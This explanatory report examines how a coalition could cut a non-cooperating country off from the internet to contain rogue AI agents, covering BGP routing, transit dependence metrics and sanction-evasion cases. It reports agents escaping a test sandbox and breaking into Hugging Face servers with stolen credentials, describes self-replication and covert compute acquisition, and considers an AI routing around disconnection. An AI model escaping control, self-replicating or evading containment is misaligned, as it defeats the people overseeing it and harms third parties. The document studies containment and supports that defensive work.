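# Cutting a Non-Cooperating Country Off from the Global Internet to Contain Rogue AI

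## What does cutting a country off from the internet mean?

Cutting a country off from the internet means stopping traffic between the networks inside it and those outside. Governments have repeatedly done this to their own countries by ordering telecom operators to disconnect. This report is about a different, so far hypothetical case, in which AI agents running on servers in one country harm people elsewhere, for instance by breaking into banks or hospitals, and that country's government will not or cannot stop them. Other states then consider closing the country's connections from outside. In this report, "isolation" means a cut that outsiders impose against the government's will, and "haven state" means the country where the agents run.

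A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own, outside the control of its developer or any user. It still needs a computer to run on, and whoever controls the building that houses the computer can turn it off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates this as relatively straightforward while the system is in data centers, and perhaps infeasible once it has spread widely across personal computers. A state's refusal to act therefore does the most damage early, when a few police visits might be enough and only that state has the authority to make them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law already obliges a state to deal with threats to life abroad that arise from its territory, including a misaligned AI, but this obligation doesn't guarantee that the state will act. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*,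 expects that dealing with an AI system entrenched around the world will require either coordination between states or unilateral violations of their sovereignty. Cutting a non-cooperating country off from the internet appeals to outsiders because they can attempt it without sending anyone into that country.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers disagree about whether the agents were "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that they did what their training had taught them to do, in a badly secured sandbox. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, described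 the further step that would create a haven problem, in which an agent obtains computing power from an outside provider and the people paying for it either do not exist or do not know that it is there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, though the capability it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In *The Fugitive Model*, a blogger writing as viniciuslisboafrederico imagines a friendly jurisdiction deliberately sheltering an AI by giving it legal standing, so that deleting it becomes a diplomatic incident, but adds that no state has moved in this direction.

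### From a server in the haven state to a bank abroad

The internet consists of networks that pass traffic to one another. Each is an autonomous system (AS), a network with one operator, one routing policy and a number that identifies it to other networks. An internet provider, a cloud company and a large bank may each run one. An AS holds internet addresses in blocks, and a block that it announces to other networks as one unit is called a prefix. For example, the prefix 203.0.113.0/24 covers the 256 addresses from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255.

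Networks learn how to reach prefixes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A bank's network announces its prefix to the networks it connects to directly. A neighbor that accepts the announcement can add its own AS number and pass it on, so a network on another continent ends up with a list of the ASes through which it can reach the bank.

Commercial agreements determine much of the traffic that networks carry for each other. In a transit agreement, one network pays another to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. In a peering agreement, two networks exchange only their own and their customers' traffic. Tier 1 networks reach the whole internet by peering with each other and buy transit from nobody. *Nation-State Routing* (Karlin, Forrest and Rexford, 2009) describes the usual custom, the "valley-free rule", under which a network passes routes that it learned from a provider or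 a peer only to its own customers. Otherwise it would carry traffic between other networks for free, or even pay to do so. The rule helps with isolation, because a small company that buys transit from one provider in the haven state and another abroad will not normally carry traffic between them. But the rule is a commercial custom, which a government or a large enough payment could change. Price alone is also unlikely to stop a haven state from seeking a replacement provider. According to *Peering Partner Recommendation for ISPs using Machine Learning* (2025), transit cost almost ten times as much as peering in the 2000s but now usually costs less per unit.

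Suppose an agent runs on a rented server in the haven state, at the address 203.0.113.10, and tries to log in to accounts at a foreign bank.

The server has the bank's domain name but needs its numerical IP address. The domain name system (DNS) is the distributed directory that translates names into these addresses. The server sends the name to a resolver, a machine that does lookups for others. Unless the resolver has a recent answer stored, it queries the root servers, then the servers for the name's ending, then the bank's own name server. It then returns the address, 198.51.100.20.

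The server puts its own address on a packet as the source and the bank's as the destination, then sends the packet to the hosting company's router. The router looks up the most specific prefix that contains the destination and forwards the packet to the next AS on the path, the national carrier from which the hosting company buys transit. The carrier sends the packet through a submarine cable to an internet exchange point (IXP), a site where many networks connect to exchange traffic, and hands it to an international transit provider there. That provider passes it to the bank's provider, which delivers it to the bank.

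The bank's reply is addressed to 203.0.113.10, so every network on the way back needs a route to the hosting company's prefix. Those routes exist only because the hosting company announced the prefix, the carrier passed the announcement abroad, and foreign networks accepted it. The reply may pass through different networks and countries than the request did. A login needs packets to travel in both directions, so it fails if either path breaks.

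BGP identifies networks by prefixes and AS numbers, not by country, so anyone who wants to isolate a state first has to work out which of them belong to it. Public registries record the country of the organization that holds each block, and they do fairly well. Karlin and colleagues could assign a country to 99% of the addresses in their data, and the assignment was right 96% of the time for the 9% of addresses they could check against router names. But the registries they used were often incomplete, and one AS can span several countries, so the boundary a coalition drew on the network would not quite match the country's borders.

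### Three ways to break the journey

Outsiders can attack the routes. The haven state's foreign transit providers can withdraw their announcements of its prefixes, other networks can configure their routers to refuse such announcements from anyone, and networks that peer with the haven state's carrier can end the arrangement (de-peering). With no route back, the bank's reply can't reach the haven state and the login fails. These are changes to router configurations, so operators can make and reverse them quickly. But if a single well-connected network keeps accepting the haven state's prefixes and passing them to others that accept them, BGP will spread the surviving path automatically. Refusing a route also doesn't necessarily stop packets from leaving the haven state, so an agent there may still be able to flood a target with junk traffic, which requires no reply.

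A network can also leave the routes in place and have its routers discard packets whose source or destination address is on a list. Karlin and colleagues record Chinese, British and Pakistani providers blocking traffic by address to censor it. Filtering by source address stops one-way floods, and a coalition could exempt a hospital or a central bank. Because filtering leaves the public routing tables unchanged, it is harder to detect from a distance than a withdrawn route.

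Filters on a path that other countries use can block those countries' traffic too. *Few Throats to Choke* (Acharya, Chakravarty and Gosain, 2018) found that over 92% of the network paths crossing Chinese autonomous systems began outside China, so Chinese censorship could affect foreigners who had no dealings with China. Similarly, a coalition that discarded everything arriving from a haven state's main carrier would also discard traffic that neighboring countries send through that carrier. The extent of the disruption depends on how many routes between other countries cross the country being cut off. Karlin and colleagues estimated each country's influence over such routes on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2009 the United States scored 0.74, Britain 0.29, China 0.07 and Iran about 0.00001, so cutting off Iran would have disturbed almost no other country's routes. These figures are old and rest on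 inferred paths, but errors of inference could hardly account for so wide a gap between the United States and Iran.

The last method is to sever the physical link by cutting a cable, unplugging equipment at an exchange point, or switching off the station where a cable comes ashore. A cut cable has to be physically repaired, which takes far longer than retyping a router command. Cutting it also disrupts everyone else whose traffic uses it. Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, concludes that shutting down the whole internet this way would be physically impossible on any useful timescale, because private links, land lines and satellites would remain. However, he thinks an attack on the main exchange points and cable landings could cut off some regions entirely. A single country is a much smaller target than the world, so his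 conclusion about the whole internet applies only partly to it.

DNS is another possible target, but a poor one against an AI agent. Twelve organizations operate the 13 root servers, and Vermeer points out that nine of these organizations have headquarters in the United States, which makes the root unusually easy for one government to reach. But servers everywhere keep copies of the root's data, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. After that, people would struggle to find websites, but an agent that had saved a list of numeric addresses could carry on, because routers don't use names.

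None of these methods touches the server itself. The agent keeps running, and it can go on talking to other machines inside the country.

### Isolation and shutdown

A shutdown is a cut that a government orders in its own country, as Egypt's did in January 2011. Nearly everything known about disconnecting whole countries comes from shutdowns, but they are an imperfect guide to isolation.

A government that orders a shutdown at home is instructing companies that it licenses and whose staff and equipment its police can reach. Outsiders who want to isolate a haven state have leverage over their own networks but very little over the carriers inside that state. Vermeer writes that Washington might be able to isolate the United States by compelling the Tier 1 providers based there to withdraw their announcements, but that a worldwide withdrawal would need control over many providers based elsewhere.

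Isolation also differs from a shutdown technically. In a shutdown, the network that originates a prefix withdraws it, and the route disappears everywhere because every path to that prefix started from the same announcement. Under isolation, the haven state's networks keep announcing their prefixes. Each foreign network has to refuse the announcements separately, and keep refusing them, while the haven state's engineers look for a network that will accept them.

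Those engineers are the biggest difference between a shutdown and an isolation. In a shutdown, citizens with phones and perhaps a smuggled satellite dish try to get around the cut, and the state tries to stop them. In an isolation, the state itself tries to get around the cut, using its treasury, diplomats, border crossings where it can lay fiber, and possibly the agents' help. Vermeer warns that a capable AI might set up new routes through systems it controls. Past shutdowns can therefore show how fast a disconnection takes effect and what it does to an economy, but they probably make disconnection look easier than it would be against a government that resists.

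A government shutdown and an isolation also differ in who chooses the exceptions. A government shutting down its own internet can keep its ministries and banks online and leave the domestic network running. In an isolation, the coalition decides which traffic still crosses the border, while the country's government decides what keeps running inside the country, including the data centers.

### Why nobody holds the switch

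No organization can order every network to stop carrying a country's traffic. Each AS sets its own policy, and BGP has no mechanism for overruling it. Vermeer looks for central points through which one state could act alone and finds few if any.

The nearest candidates are the five regional internet registries, which allocate addresses and are at the root of a system of certificates that networks can use to check routing announcements. Vermeer describes how someone who controlled the certificates could revoke those of a targeted AS, so that networks using BGPSec, a cryptographically protected version of BGP, would reject its updates. But few networks use BGPSec, and the rest would go on exchanging routes as before. In a nonrepresentative 2022 survey of participants in a routing-security initiative, who presumably care more than most about routing security, only 15% had even reviewed or tested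 an early implementation of BGPSec.

Power over routing is nonetheless concentrated. Acharya and colleagues mapped the paths from networks worldwide to the 100 most popular websites and found that 92.4% of the paths passed through at least one of 30 ASes, out of some 55,000. Level 3, an American company's network, appeared on about a third. They did not weight paths by traffic, so a tiny network's route counted as much as a huge one's. Company mergers will also have changed the list since 2018. Even so, a coalition would start by contacting a few dozen firms.

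In that list, 15 of the 30 ASes had their headquarters in the United States, four in Russia and two in China. An American-led coalition might be able to bring in the US-based ASes by law or persuasion. If Russia or China sided with the haven state, their carriers could keep accepting its prefixes and announcing them to the rest of the world. Every network in the coalition would then have to decide whether to refuse those routes too.

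## How many connections would have to be closed?

A coalition that wanted to isolate a haven state would first have to list the links that carry traffic across that state's border. A physical list would name the submarine cables that land on the coast, the fiber lines that cross land borders and the satellite services that work inside the country. A commercial list would name the foreign networks that sell transit to networks in the country or peer with them. The two lists rarely have the same length, and closing everything on one may leave much of the other open.

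### Cables and contracts

If three internet providers in a country each buy transit from a different foreign company but all send their traffic through one submarine cable, disconnecting them would take either three cancelled contracts or one cable cut. If a state carrier instead uses five cables but buys all its transit from one foreign company, ending that contract would take the country offline until the carrier signed another, whereas physically disconnecting the country would mean cutting all five cables. Carriers can also lease capacity on a cable to an exchange point abroad and buy transit there, from a seller that may have no equipment in the haven state.

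In *Disjoint in Name Only*, Sahoo and Acharya (2026) measured how often apparently separate routes share physical sites. They looked up the buildings that 47 large operators from ten world regions list in PeeringDB, a public directory of where networks interconnect. For every pair of operators, they divided the number of buildings both use by the number used by at least one of them. This ratio averaged 0.094 for pairs in the same region and 0.024 for pairs in different regions. One campus in Marseille housed 153 of the pairs, the number that 18 operators in one place would form.

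Submarine cables cluster even more. Sahoo and Acharya examined 68 cable systems in twelve intercontinental corridors and found that between 31% and 100% of the cable pairs in a corridor came ashore inside the same coastal zone, defined by a 25 km radius. Ten of the eleven pairs of cables damaged together in 2024 also shared a zone by this measure.

These figures show which sites operators share, but not which site a given packet passes through, and PeeringDB includes only what operators choose to list. Still, the figures suggest that there are often fewer physical sites to close than the number of commercial links implies. A coalition could take advantage of this only where a shared site mainly serves the haven state. Shutting the Marseille campus would disrupt service for the customers of every operator there, most of whom would have nothing to do with the dispute.

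Satellite service is another connection that would have to be closed, and it does not cross the border at any particular place. In Niger, Starlink carried 60% of a sample of internet requests in one week of October 2026, according to João Tomé (2026) in *The Internet Brief*, a newsletter from the address-data company IPinfo.

### Scoring a country's dependence on one network

Karlin and colleagues made an early attempt at country-level counting in 2009. They inferred the paths between every pair of the roughly 290,000 prefixes then in use, over 84 billion paths, and listed the countries each one crossed. The inference was rough. On test data, the algorithm got the exact sequence of networks right 54% of the time and included it among its alternatives 80% of the time. Their scores also measure how much other countries rely on a given country, but isolating that country depends on how much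 it relies on them.

Later work turned the question around. Leyba, Edwards and colleagues (2019), in *Borders and Gateways*, estimated what share of a country's international paths each of its border networks could intercept. Gamero-Garrido, Carisimo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Nations' Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering*, weighted by addresses instead of paths, so that a network serving a large mobile operator scores higher than one serving a handful of small offices. They call their metric Country-level Transit Influence (CTI). It runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much of the traffic bound for a country's addresses a given transit network carries:

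$$CTI = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} w_m \sum_{p \in P_m} \frac{a_p / A}{d_{m,p}}$$

- $M$ is a set of monitors outside the country, and $|M|$ is the number of them. A monitor is a router whose operator shares its chosen routes with a public archive.
- $P_m$ is the set of prefixes that monitor $m$ prefers to reach through the network being scored. The inner sum covers only these.
- $a_p$ is the number of addresses in prefix $p$ located in the country, and $A$ is the country's total.
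- $d_{m,p}$ is the number of network hops between the scored network and the prefix. It equals 1 for a direct provider and 2 for the provider's provider.
- $w_m$ is $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of monitors in the same network that see the prefix, so a company that hosts five monitors doesn't get five votes.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues divide by $d_{m,p}$ because monitors miss backup links. The further a network is from the addresses, the more likely it is that an unrecorded path goes around it. They also exclude a network's own monitors when scoring it. Where ten or more networks host monitors, they discard the highest and lowest 10% of the results.

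An invented country has ten local networks, each holding one block of 256 addresses. Three foreign companies connect it to the rest of the internet. Coast sells transit to six of the local networks, Ridge to three, and Delta to one. Ridge also buys transit from Coast. Two monitors in different networks record the routes, so $w_m$ is 1 for both and $|M|$ is 2. The first monitor reaches Ridge through Coast, and the second connects directly to Ridge.

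Coast's six customers hold 0.6 of the country's addresses, and Coast is one hop away from them on the paths seen from both monitors. On paths from the first monitor, Coast is also two hops away from Ridge's three customers, which adds 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15. Coast scores 0.75 from the first monitor and 0.6 from the second, which average to a CTI of 0.675. Ridge scores 0.3 and Delta scores 0.1. The three scores add up to more than 1 because Coast and Ridge carry traffic to the same three local networks.

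In this example, the coalition persuades Coast to drop the country. Six local networks lose their connection, but Ridge's three customers stay online because Ridge still connects directly to the second monitor's network. Then Ridge drops the country too. Only Delta remains, with a score of 0.1. By commercial custom, Delta's single customer would not carry other networks' traffic, but the haven state's government can order it to. All ten networks are then back online through what was the least important link. That link may be slow, but logging in to a foreign bank takes very little capacity.

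So a high CTI score can show a coalition which company to call first, but not how many companies it would have to call. *Charting Censorship Resilience and Global Internet Reachability* (Ivanović, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that fits isolation better, although it was designed mainly to study censorship. The measure is the fraction of all source-destination pairs that still have a path avoiding every network in a chosen set, $X$, so isolation is complete only when it is 0. If $X$ is Coast and Ridge, and Delta can reach every destination, the result is 0.1 while the commercial custom holds and 1 once the government suspends it.

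### How concentrated are real countries?

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues applied CTI to March 2020 data for 75 countries that get most of their international traffic through transit and together have about a billion internet users. In 34 of these countries, a single network could observe traffic bound for more than 40% of the country's addresses. In the median country, the figure was 35%. Cuba, Libya, Sierra Leone and the Solomon Islands each had a network with a CTI score above 0.75, while no network reached 0.2 in Chad, Bangladesh, Belarus, Turkey or North Macedonia.

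The researchers checked the results with six network operators, in Colombia, Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Cameroon. The operators confirmed 27 of the 30 networks on the lists of their countries' five most influential, rejected one and couldn't confirm two. On longer lists totalling 57 networks, they confirmed 79%. This is decent support for the rankings, but the operators didn't judge whether the scores were right. None of them worked in Cuba or Libya, where the scores are most extreme.

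Some networks are influential in many countries. Lumen, the American company that absorbed Level 3, was in the top five in 25 of the 75 countries, and the Swedish carrier Telia (now Arelion) and the American carrier Cogent were in the top five in 24 each. Huffaker, Fontugne and colleagues found in *On the Importance of Being an AS* (2023) that American networks had a significant role in the international paths to 196 of 255 countries and territories. A coalition that included the United States and Sweden would already have jurisdiction over many of the companies it needed.

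However, the top network is often a domestic one. In 26 of the 75 countries, at least one of the five highest-scoring networks belonged to a government. Cuba's top network, with a CTI of 0.96, is ETECSA, the state telecom company. When the government that refuses to act against the agents controls the main chokepoint, outsiders have to work on the foreign networks one step beyond it. Those networks get lower scores because they are farther away. Cuba's second-ranked network scores only about 0.18, but it might matter more to the coalition than ETECSA.

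The table compares five countries of different kinds. It includes the number of land neighbors because each neighbor's government could let a replacement cable across its border.

| Country | Land neighbors | Main networks at the border | Measured dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 3 | Land routes can lead only to China, Russia or South Korea | Not on Huffaker and colleagues' 2021 list of countries that rely heavily on Russian networks |
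| Cuba | 0 | ETECSA, state-owned | CTI of 0.96 for ETECSA in 2020 (Gamero-Garrido and colleagues) |
| Turkmenistan | 4 | Russian networks prominent | Russian networks score above 20% on paths into the country in 2021 (Huffaker and colleagues) |
| Iran | 7 | Two gateways, TIC and IPM | TIC carries most international traffic (Aceto and colleagues) |
| Russia | 14 | Several large Russian carriers and many foreign ones | No network on more than about a third of inbound paths in 2021 (Huffaker and colleagues) |

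In theory, Cuba is the simplest case. Its only land border is with the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, so any replacement link would have to come by sea or satellite. North Korea borders only China, Russia and South Korea, and South Korea would presumably side with the coalition. China is more likely than Russia to be North Korea's main route out, because North Korea is not on the list of countries that rely on Russian networks, but this is an inference, not a measurement. Either way, isolating North Korea would depend much more on decisions in Beijing and Moscow than on how many cables it has. Isolating Turkmenistan, which has no ocean coast, would similarly depend on Russia.

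Iran has just two international gateways, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026). The Institute for Research in Fundamental Sciences (IPM) opened the country's first international connection in the 1990s and still serves mainly universities and research centers. The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) carries most of the rest. IPM's connection is technically separate from TIC's, but the state censors both. Using data from Qrator, a network security company, the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes internet access, lists Iran among the more populous countries with relatively high unreliability. In Qrator's *Resilience of national Internet segments in 2024*, a country's score is the share of its networks that would lose global connectivity if its single most critical network failed.

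The Iranian government can easily cut the country off at its two gateways, but a foreign coalition would find it harder. On January 8, 2026, during a government shutdown, TIC dropped its connections to several transit providers, including Russia's Rostelecom and Gulf Bridge International, and to all the networks with which it exchanged traffic for free. Yet about 98% of Iran's usual IPv4 address space stayed visible in the global routing system. (IPv4 is the older and still more common type of internet address.) Filtering at the edge of the Iranian network, rather than the loss of routes, stopped the traffic. The remaining providers were enough to announce almost all of the country's addresses, so a coalition that had persuaded only the dropped providers to leave would have achieved little. The remaining connections may have had much less capacity, though, which routing data can't show.

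Internet test traces suggest that Russian carriers already have the links to serve Iran. *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (2025) examines traces from a worldwide network of volunteer-hosted probes and finds that Russia was by far the most common transit country, appearing in 42.4% of traces for Kazakhstan, 72.6% for Tajikistan and 80.7% for Iran. The traces ran between probes in the same country or region, so these shares probably don't apply to traffic between, say, Tehran and London.

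For Russia, the answer depends heavily on the method of counting. Huffaker and colleagues used two measures. A network's customer cone covers everything it can reach through its customers, their customers and so on, while hegemony estimates how often the network actually lies on the paths that others choose. In April 2021, Lumen's cone held 97% of Russia's addresses and Arelion's held 86%, but Lumen was on only 6% of the paths into Russia and Arelion on 11%. Judging by the cones alone, two foreign companies might seem able to switch Russia off, but the hegemony figures show that most traffic was already going by other routes. The two measures are consistent because the same address can be in many cones at once.

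Losing individual providers therefore changed little. Lumen and Cogent announced in March 2022 that they would stop doing business in Russia, but they didn't promise to stop connecting with Russian providers elsewhere. By March 2023, Cogent's cone had grown from 36% of Russian addresses to about 67%. Eight of the ten largest cones belonged to foreign networks in both years, though Orange and RETN had replaced GTT and NTT in the top ten. Russia still depended heavily on foreign carriers as a group, but it had enough of them to manage without any one.

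### What the counts miss

All of these measures depend on assigning addresses to countries. João Tomé reports that in October 2026, 2.43% of the African-registered addresses that IPinfo could measure answered from outside Africa. IPinfo tested this with reply times, because even at the speed of light a signal can't cross an ocean and return within a few milliseconds. Four blocks registered to one company, Cloud Innovation, accounted for 81% of the addresses found outside Africa, and without them the share would have been 0.5%. So the error is small on average but can be large for one owner. A coalition that blocked prefixes by country of registration could cut off machines on another continent.

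The opposite mistake would matter more for rogue AI. Huffaker and colleagues found that Amazon announces many prefixes used in Australia from a network registered in the United States. If a foreign cloud company ran a data center in a haven state, its servers there could look American in the registry, and a filter built from a list of the haven state's networks would let them through. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues reduce this problem by using a commercial database of addresses' physical locations, which supplied 95% of their assignments. Such databases identify countries fairly reliably, but the data center's owner could still connect it to the rest of its network over private lines that public routing archives don't record.

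Private interconnection is a larger gap in the data, because two companies can run a cable between their routers in the same building and exchange traffic without announcing it to anyone else. CTI leaves out direct links between local networks and large cloud or content companies, and it doesn't work for countries that rely mainly on peering. Similarly, the study excluded Iran because test packets entering the country almost never crossed its border over an identifiable transit link. Countries with many peering links are likely to be harder to isolate, and their links are also the hardest to count.

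Public routing data also omit backup routes. A router announces only the path it currently prefers, so a backup link may appear in the data only after the main link fails. Any count made beforehand is therefore a minimum. A coalition would probably discover some of the haven state's links only after closing others, and its engineers would have to keep watching for new ones.

The counts describe a particular month, and governments can change them. A Sudanese operator told Gamero-Garrido and colleagues that until recently only two companies in Sudan were licensed to provide international connections. A haven state could license more in a day, though the new companies would still need somewhere to connect. Taiwan reduced its exposure to China quickly. Between April 2021 and March 2023, China Telecom fell from seventh to 77th in Huffaker and colleagues' data among networks ranked by their reach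 into Taiwan. Within three years of Russia's annexation in 2014, Crimea went from relying on local and Western networks to relying on Russian ones.

Crimea's shift took years, but its old connections still worked during that time. A haven state that had lost most of its routes would have a much stronger reason to hurry. If a neighbor already had fiber across the border, its carrier could start providing transit by changing router settings, without building a new line.

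## How could foreign networks stop carrying a country's traffic?

A coalition's smallest step would be to get one foreign transit provider to drop the haven state's carrier. If that isn't enough, the coalition can turn to the carrier's peers and the exchange points where it connects to them, then to networks that have never dealt with the carrier, and finally to the registries that record who holds which addresses.

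### A provider ends its service

A transit provider stops serving a customer by shutting down the BGP session between their routers. It then has no route from the customer to pass on to other networks, and it stops accepting the customer's packets. An engineer can do this in minutes. The provider needs nobody's agreement, though its government may order it to act.

On March 3, 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Cogent told its Russian customers that it would end their service at 5 p.m. GMT the next day because of the new sanctions and the uncertain security situation. According to Madory (2022), writing for the network-monitoring company Kentik, the mobile operator VEON and the fiber operator Transtelecom lost Cogent's transit five minutes after the deadline. The state carrier Rostelecom and the mobile operator Megafon still had it three days later.

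The letter also announced that Cogent would take back the addresses it had provided. A small company that uses its provider's addresses has to give its servers new ones before another provider can take over. A national carrier normally holds its own addresses, so it can switch providers without changing them.

Ending a contract also restricts a network less than refusing to carry its traffic does. After March 4, Cogent's other customers could still reach VEON through any third network that connected to both companies.

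### Three of four providers leave

Suppose a haven state has a single international carrier, which buys transit from four foreign companies called Amber, Birch, Cedar and Dune. All four are Tier 1 networks and peer with one another. A foreign bank also buys transit from Amber, which at first hands the bank's traffic for the haven state directly to the carrier.

Amber then closes its session with the carrier. Its routers delete the direct route but still have three others, because Birch, Cedar and Dune each announce the carrier's prefixes to their peers. The valley-free rule allows this because the carrier is their paying customer. The three routes are equally long, so Amber's settings or BGP's tie-breaking rules decide between them, and in this case they select the route through Birch. Amber announces the new path to the bank, whose staff notice nothing. Birch then closes its session with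 the carrier, followed by Cedar.

| Providers still serving the carrier | Path from the bank to the carrier |
|---|---|
| Amber, Birch, Cedar, Dune | Amber, carrier |
| Birch, Cedar, Dune | Amber, Birch, carrier |
| Cedar, Dune | Amber, Cedar, carrier |
| Dune | Amber, Dune, carrier |
| None | No path |

Each change takes seconds to a few minutes, and no person has to approve it. Amber's managers may think they have cut off the haven state, but their routers are still carrying the bank's traffic there through Dune.

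The carrier loses capacity. If it had 100 gigabits per second with each of four providers and used 60 of each at busy times, it now has to fit 240 gigabits per second of demand into 100. Most video would fail until Dune installed more equipment. But the carrier chooses what gets through, and the haven state's government could have it prioritize the agents' traffic.

The coalition can then try to persuade Dune. If Dune has its headquarters or many customers in a coalition country, a sanctions order may be enough. If a government friendly to the haven state owns Dune, the coalition has little to offer, and Dune can charge a desperate customer whatever it likes.

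Alternatively, Amber, Birch and Cedar can refuse the carrier's routes when Dune announces them. The bank, which depends on Amber, then loses its path to the carrier. Dune's customers keep theirs, as does any company that buys transit from both Amber and Dune. The three could also threaten to stop peering with Dune altogether, but carrying out the threat would cut their own customers off from Dune's, including those with no connection to the dispute.

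Rostelecom was better placed in 2022 than the carrier in this example. Madory listed Vodafone, Telecom Italia Sparkle, Lumen and Arelion among the providers Rostelecom could still use without Cogent. Lumen, the largest foreign seller of transit to Russia, at first did no more than stop selling new services and end a contract with one Russian financial institution. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that by March 8 Lumen was withdrawing too. That day, the monitoring company ThousandEyes found Rostelecom still announcing a Russian customer's routes to Cogent, Arelion and Lumen.

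The measured effect was small, though the measurements count links and don't show how much traffic Russia lost. *How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?*, published by LACNIC, the address registry for Latin America, compares links between Russian networks and three Tier 1 providers on February 1 and March 19. Arelion dropped 13 links and added six, Lumen dropped seven and added two, and Cogent dropped eight and added none. Some of this turnover would have happened without a war. Transit contracts usually run for a year, so more links might have lapsed later. Madory expected congestion as the remaining providers took on Cogent's traffic.

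### When every provider leaves

McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, had only two transit providers, and no government was protecting it. Its customers ran the control servers of six large botnets, networks of infected computers that send spam on command. Complaints to the company had achieved nothing. In November 2008, the journalist Brian Krebs, then at the *Washington Post*, showed his findings to the providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Both withdrew service, and McColo went offline on November 11.

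The infected computers were scattered around the world and stayed infected, but they no longer received orders. Claburn (2008), in *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo*, reported an average of 11.9 spam messages per second over the next 24 hours, down 60% from 30.1 the month before. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam sources, gives the same percentage in *Another one bytes the dust*. Other estimates of the drop ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus says the low estimates came from companies that counted spam only after their blocklists had removed most of it.

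Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, checked the mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider had been rejecting up to 900,000 messages a day because they were addressed to people who didn't exist. After McColo was disconnected, it rejected about 50,000 a day.

McColo got back online four days later, when a reseller, which Spamhaus assumes had not heard the news, connected it to the network of Telia (now Arelion) in San Jose. The botnets started sending spam again, and Telia cancelled the connection within hours.

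The spammers then moved their control servers elsewhere, some of them to Russia. *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that spam volumes began to rise after two weeks and were back at their old level after four months. Google's researchers thought that spammers were also changing their botnets to survive another cutoff, by making them sturdier or running them below full capacity.

Cutting off McColo is the clearest success on record for this method, and the effect lasted between two weeks and four months. A haven state would have advantages over McColo. It could pay more, sign contracts through embassies or friendly state companies, and keep looking for another provider after the first replacement cancelled.

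### Peers and exchange points

De-peering achieves little against a carrier that still has transit providers, because the carrier can send the same traffic through them. It pays more, and the path may be longer, but nobody goes offline.

Peering matters more once the carrier has lost its transit. If the carrier still peers with a large cloud company, every server the company rents out remains reachable from the haven state. Under the valley-free rule, the cloud company wouldn't pass the carrier's routes on to other networks, but an agent could get around this by renting a server in the company's cloud and forwarding its traffic through it. A coalition that had removed every transit provider would still have to deal with the carrier's peers one by one, and some of those links don't appear in public data.

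At an exchange point, members plug their routers into a shared switch. The operator can expel a member by turning off its port, which ends all of the member's sessions across the switch. This takes minutes once the operator has decided, though a member-owned exchange may take longer to decide. Members with private links to each other can still exchange traffic.

Vermeer names exchanges in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, among the handful that carry a disproportionate share of the backbone's traffic. Four of the five are in Europe or the United States, so a Western coalition could quickly bar a carrier from the most useful exchanges. But PeeringDB lists more than 1,000 exchanges with at least two connected networks. The carrier could lease capacity to reach one outside the coalition, where it would need only one large member to sell it transit.

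### Networks everywhere refuse the country's routes

Networks that have no contract with the carrier can still refuse to use routes to it. An operator can reject the haven state's prefixes and also have its routers ignore any path that contains the carrier's AS number, which catches prefixes that nobody has listed yet. A single network can load such a filter in minutes, but getting thousands of networks in dozens of countries to load it could take weeks, and each would have to keep it up to date.

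Vermeer concludes in a RAND paper that, to shut down the global internet by withdrawing routes, a government would need to control most or nearly all of the Tier 1 providers at the same time. There is no official list of these providers, although one could infer the important ones from the size of their customer cones. His estimate is for a worldwide shutdown, and he deliberately left out measures against a single country or region.

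Cutting off a single country may require far fewer companies. In the example, four would be enough if all four agreed. If Dune refuses, the coalition has to filter instead, and the number needed rises back toward Vermeer's figure, because every Tier 1 network that keeps accepting the carrier's routes leaves its customers in contact with the haven state. Vermeer also expects monitoring systems to detect a worldwide withdrawal and trigger automatic reversals. That problem would disappear with a single country, because operators who had chosen to filter it would have no reason to reverse the change. They could also still use the internet to coordinate.

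Filters on AS numbers also affect other countries. VEON and Transtelecom carry traffic into Central Asia and Mongolia, and Madory found that Cogent's departure affected Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. If networks everywhere refused paths containing those two carriers, any Central Asian network with no other route would go offline along with Russia.

The haven state could also change the identifiers that the filters match. It could register new AS numbers through front companies abroad, or Dune could announce the carrier's prefixes as its own and leave the carrier's number out of the path. If the coalition blocked the prefixes too, Dune could lend the carrier some of its own addresses, and thousands of users could share each address. The coalition would then have to block part of Dune's network, and perhaps some of Dune's other customers.

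Hosting companies under sanctions already change their identifiers. On May 20, 2025, the European Union sanctioned Stark Industries, a web host registered in Britain, for enabling Russian state-backed cyberattacks. News of the plan had leaked 12 days earlier. *One Step Ahead*, a study of registry records by the security company Recorded Future, traces the host's changes. In April, Stark Industries transferred its Russian prefixes to a new company in Moscow. By May 16, its AS number belonged to another new company, in Moldova. On May 29, other prefixes began moving to WorkTitans, a Dutch firm that presented itself as a recruitment agency and obtained a new AS number on June 24. Recorded Future judged the sanctions largely ineffective.

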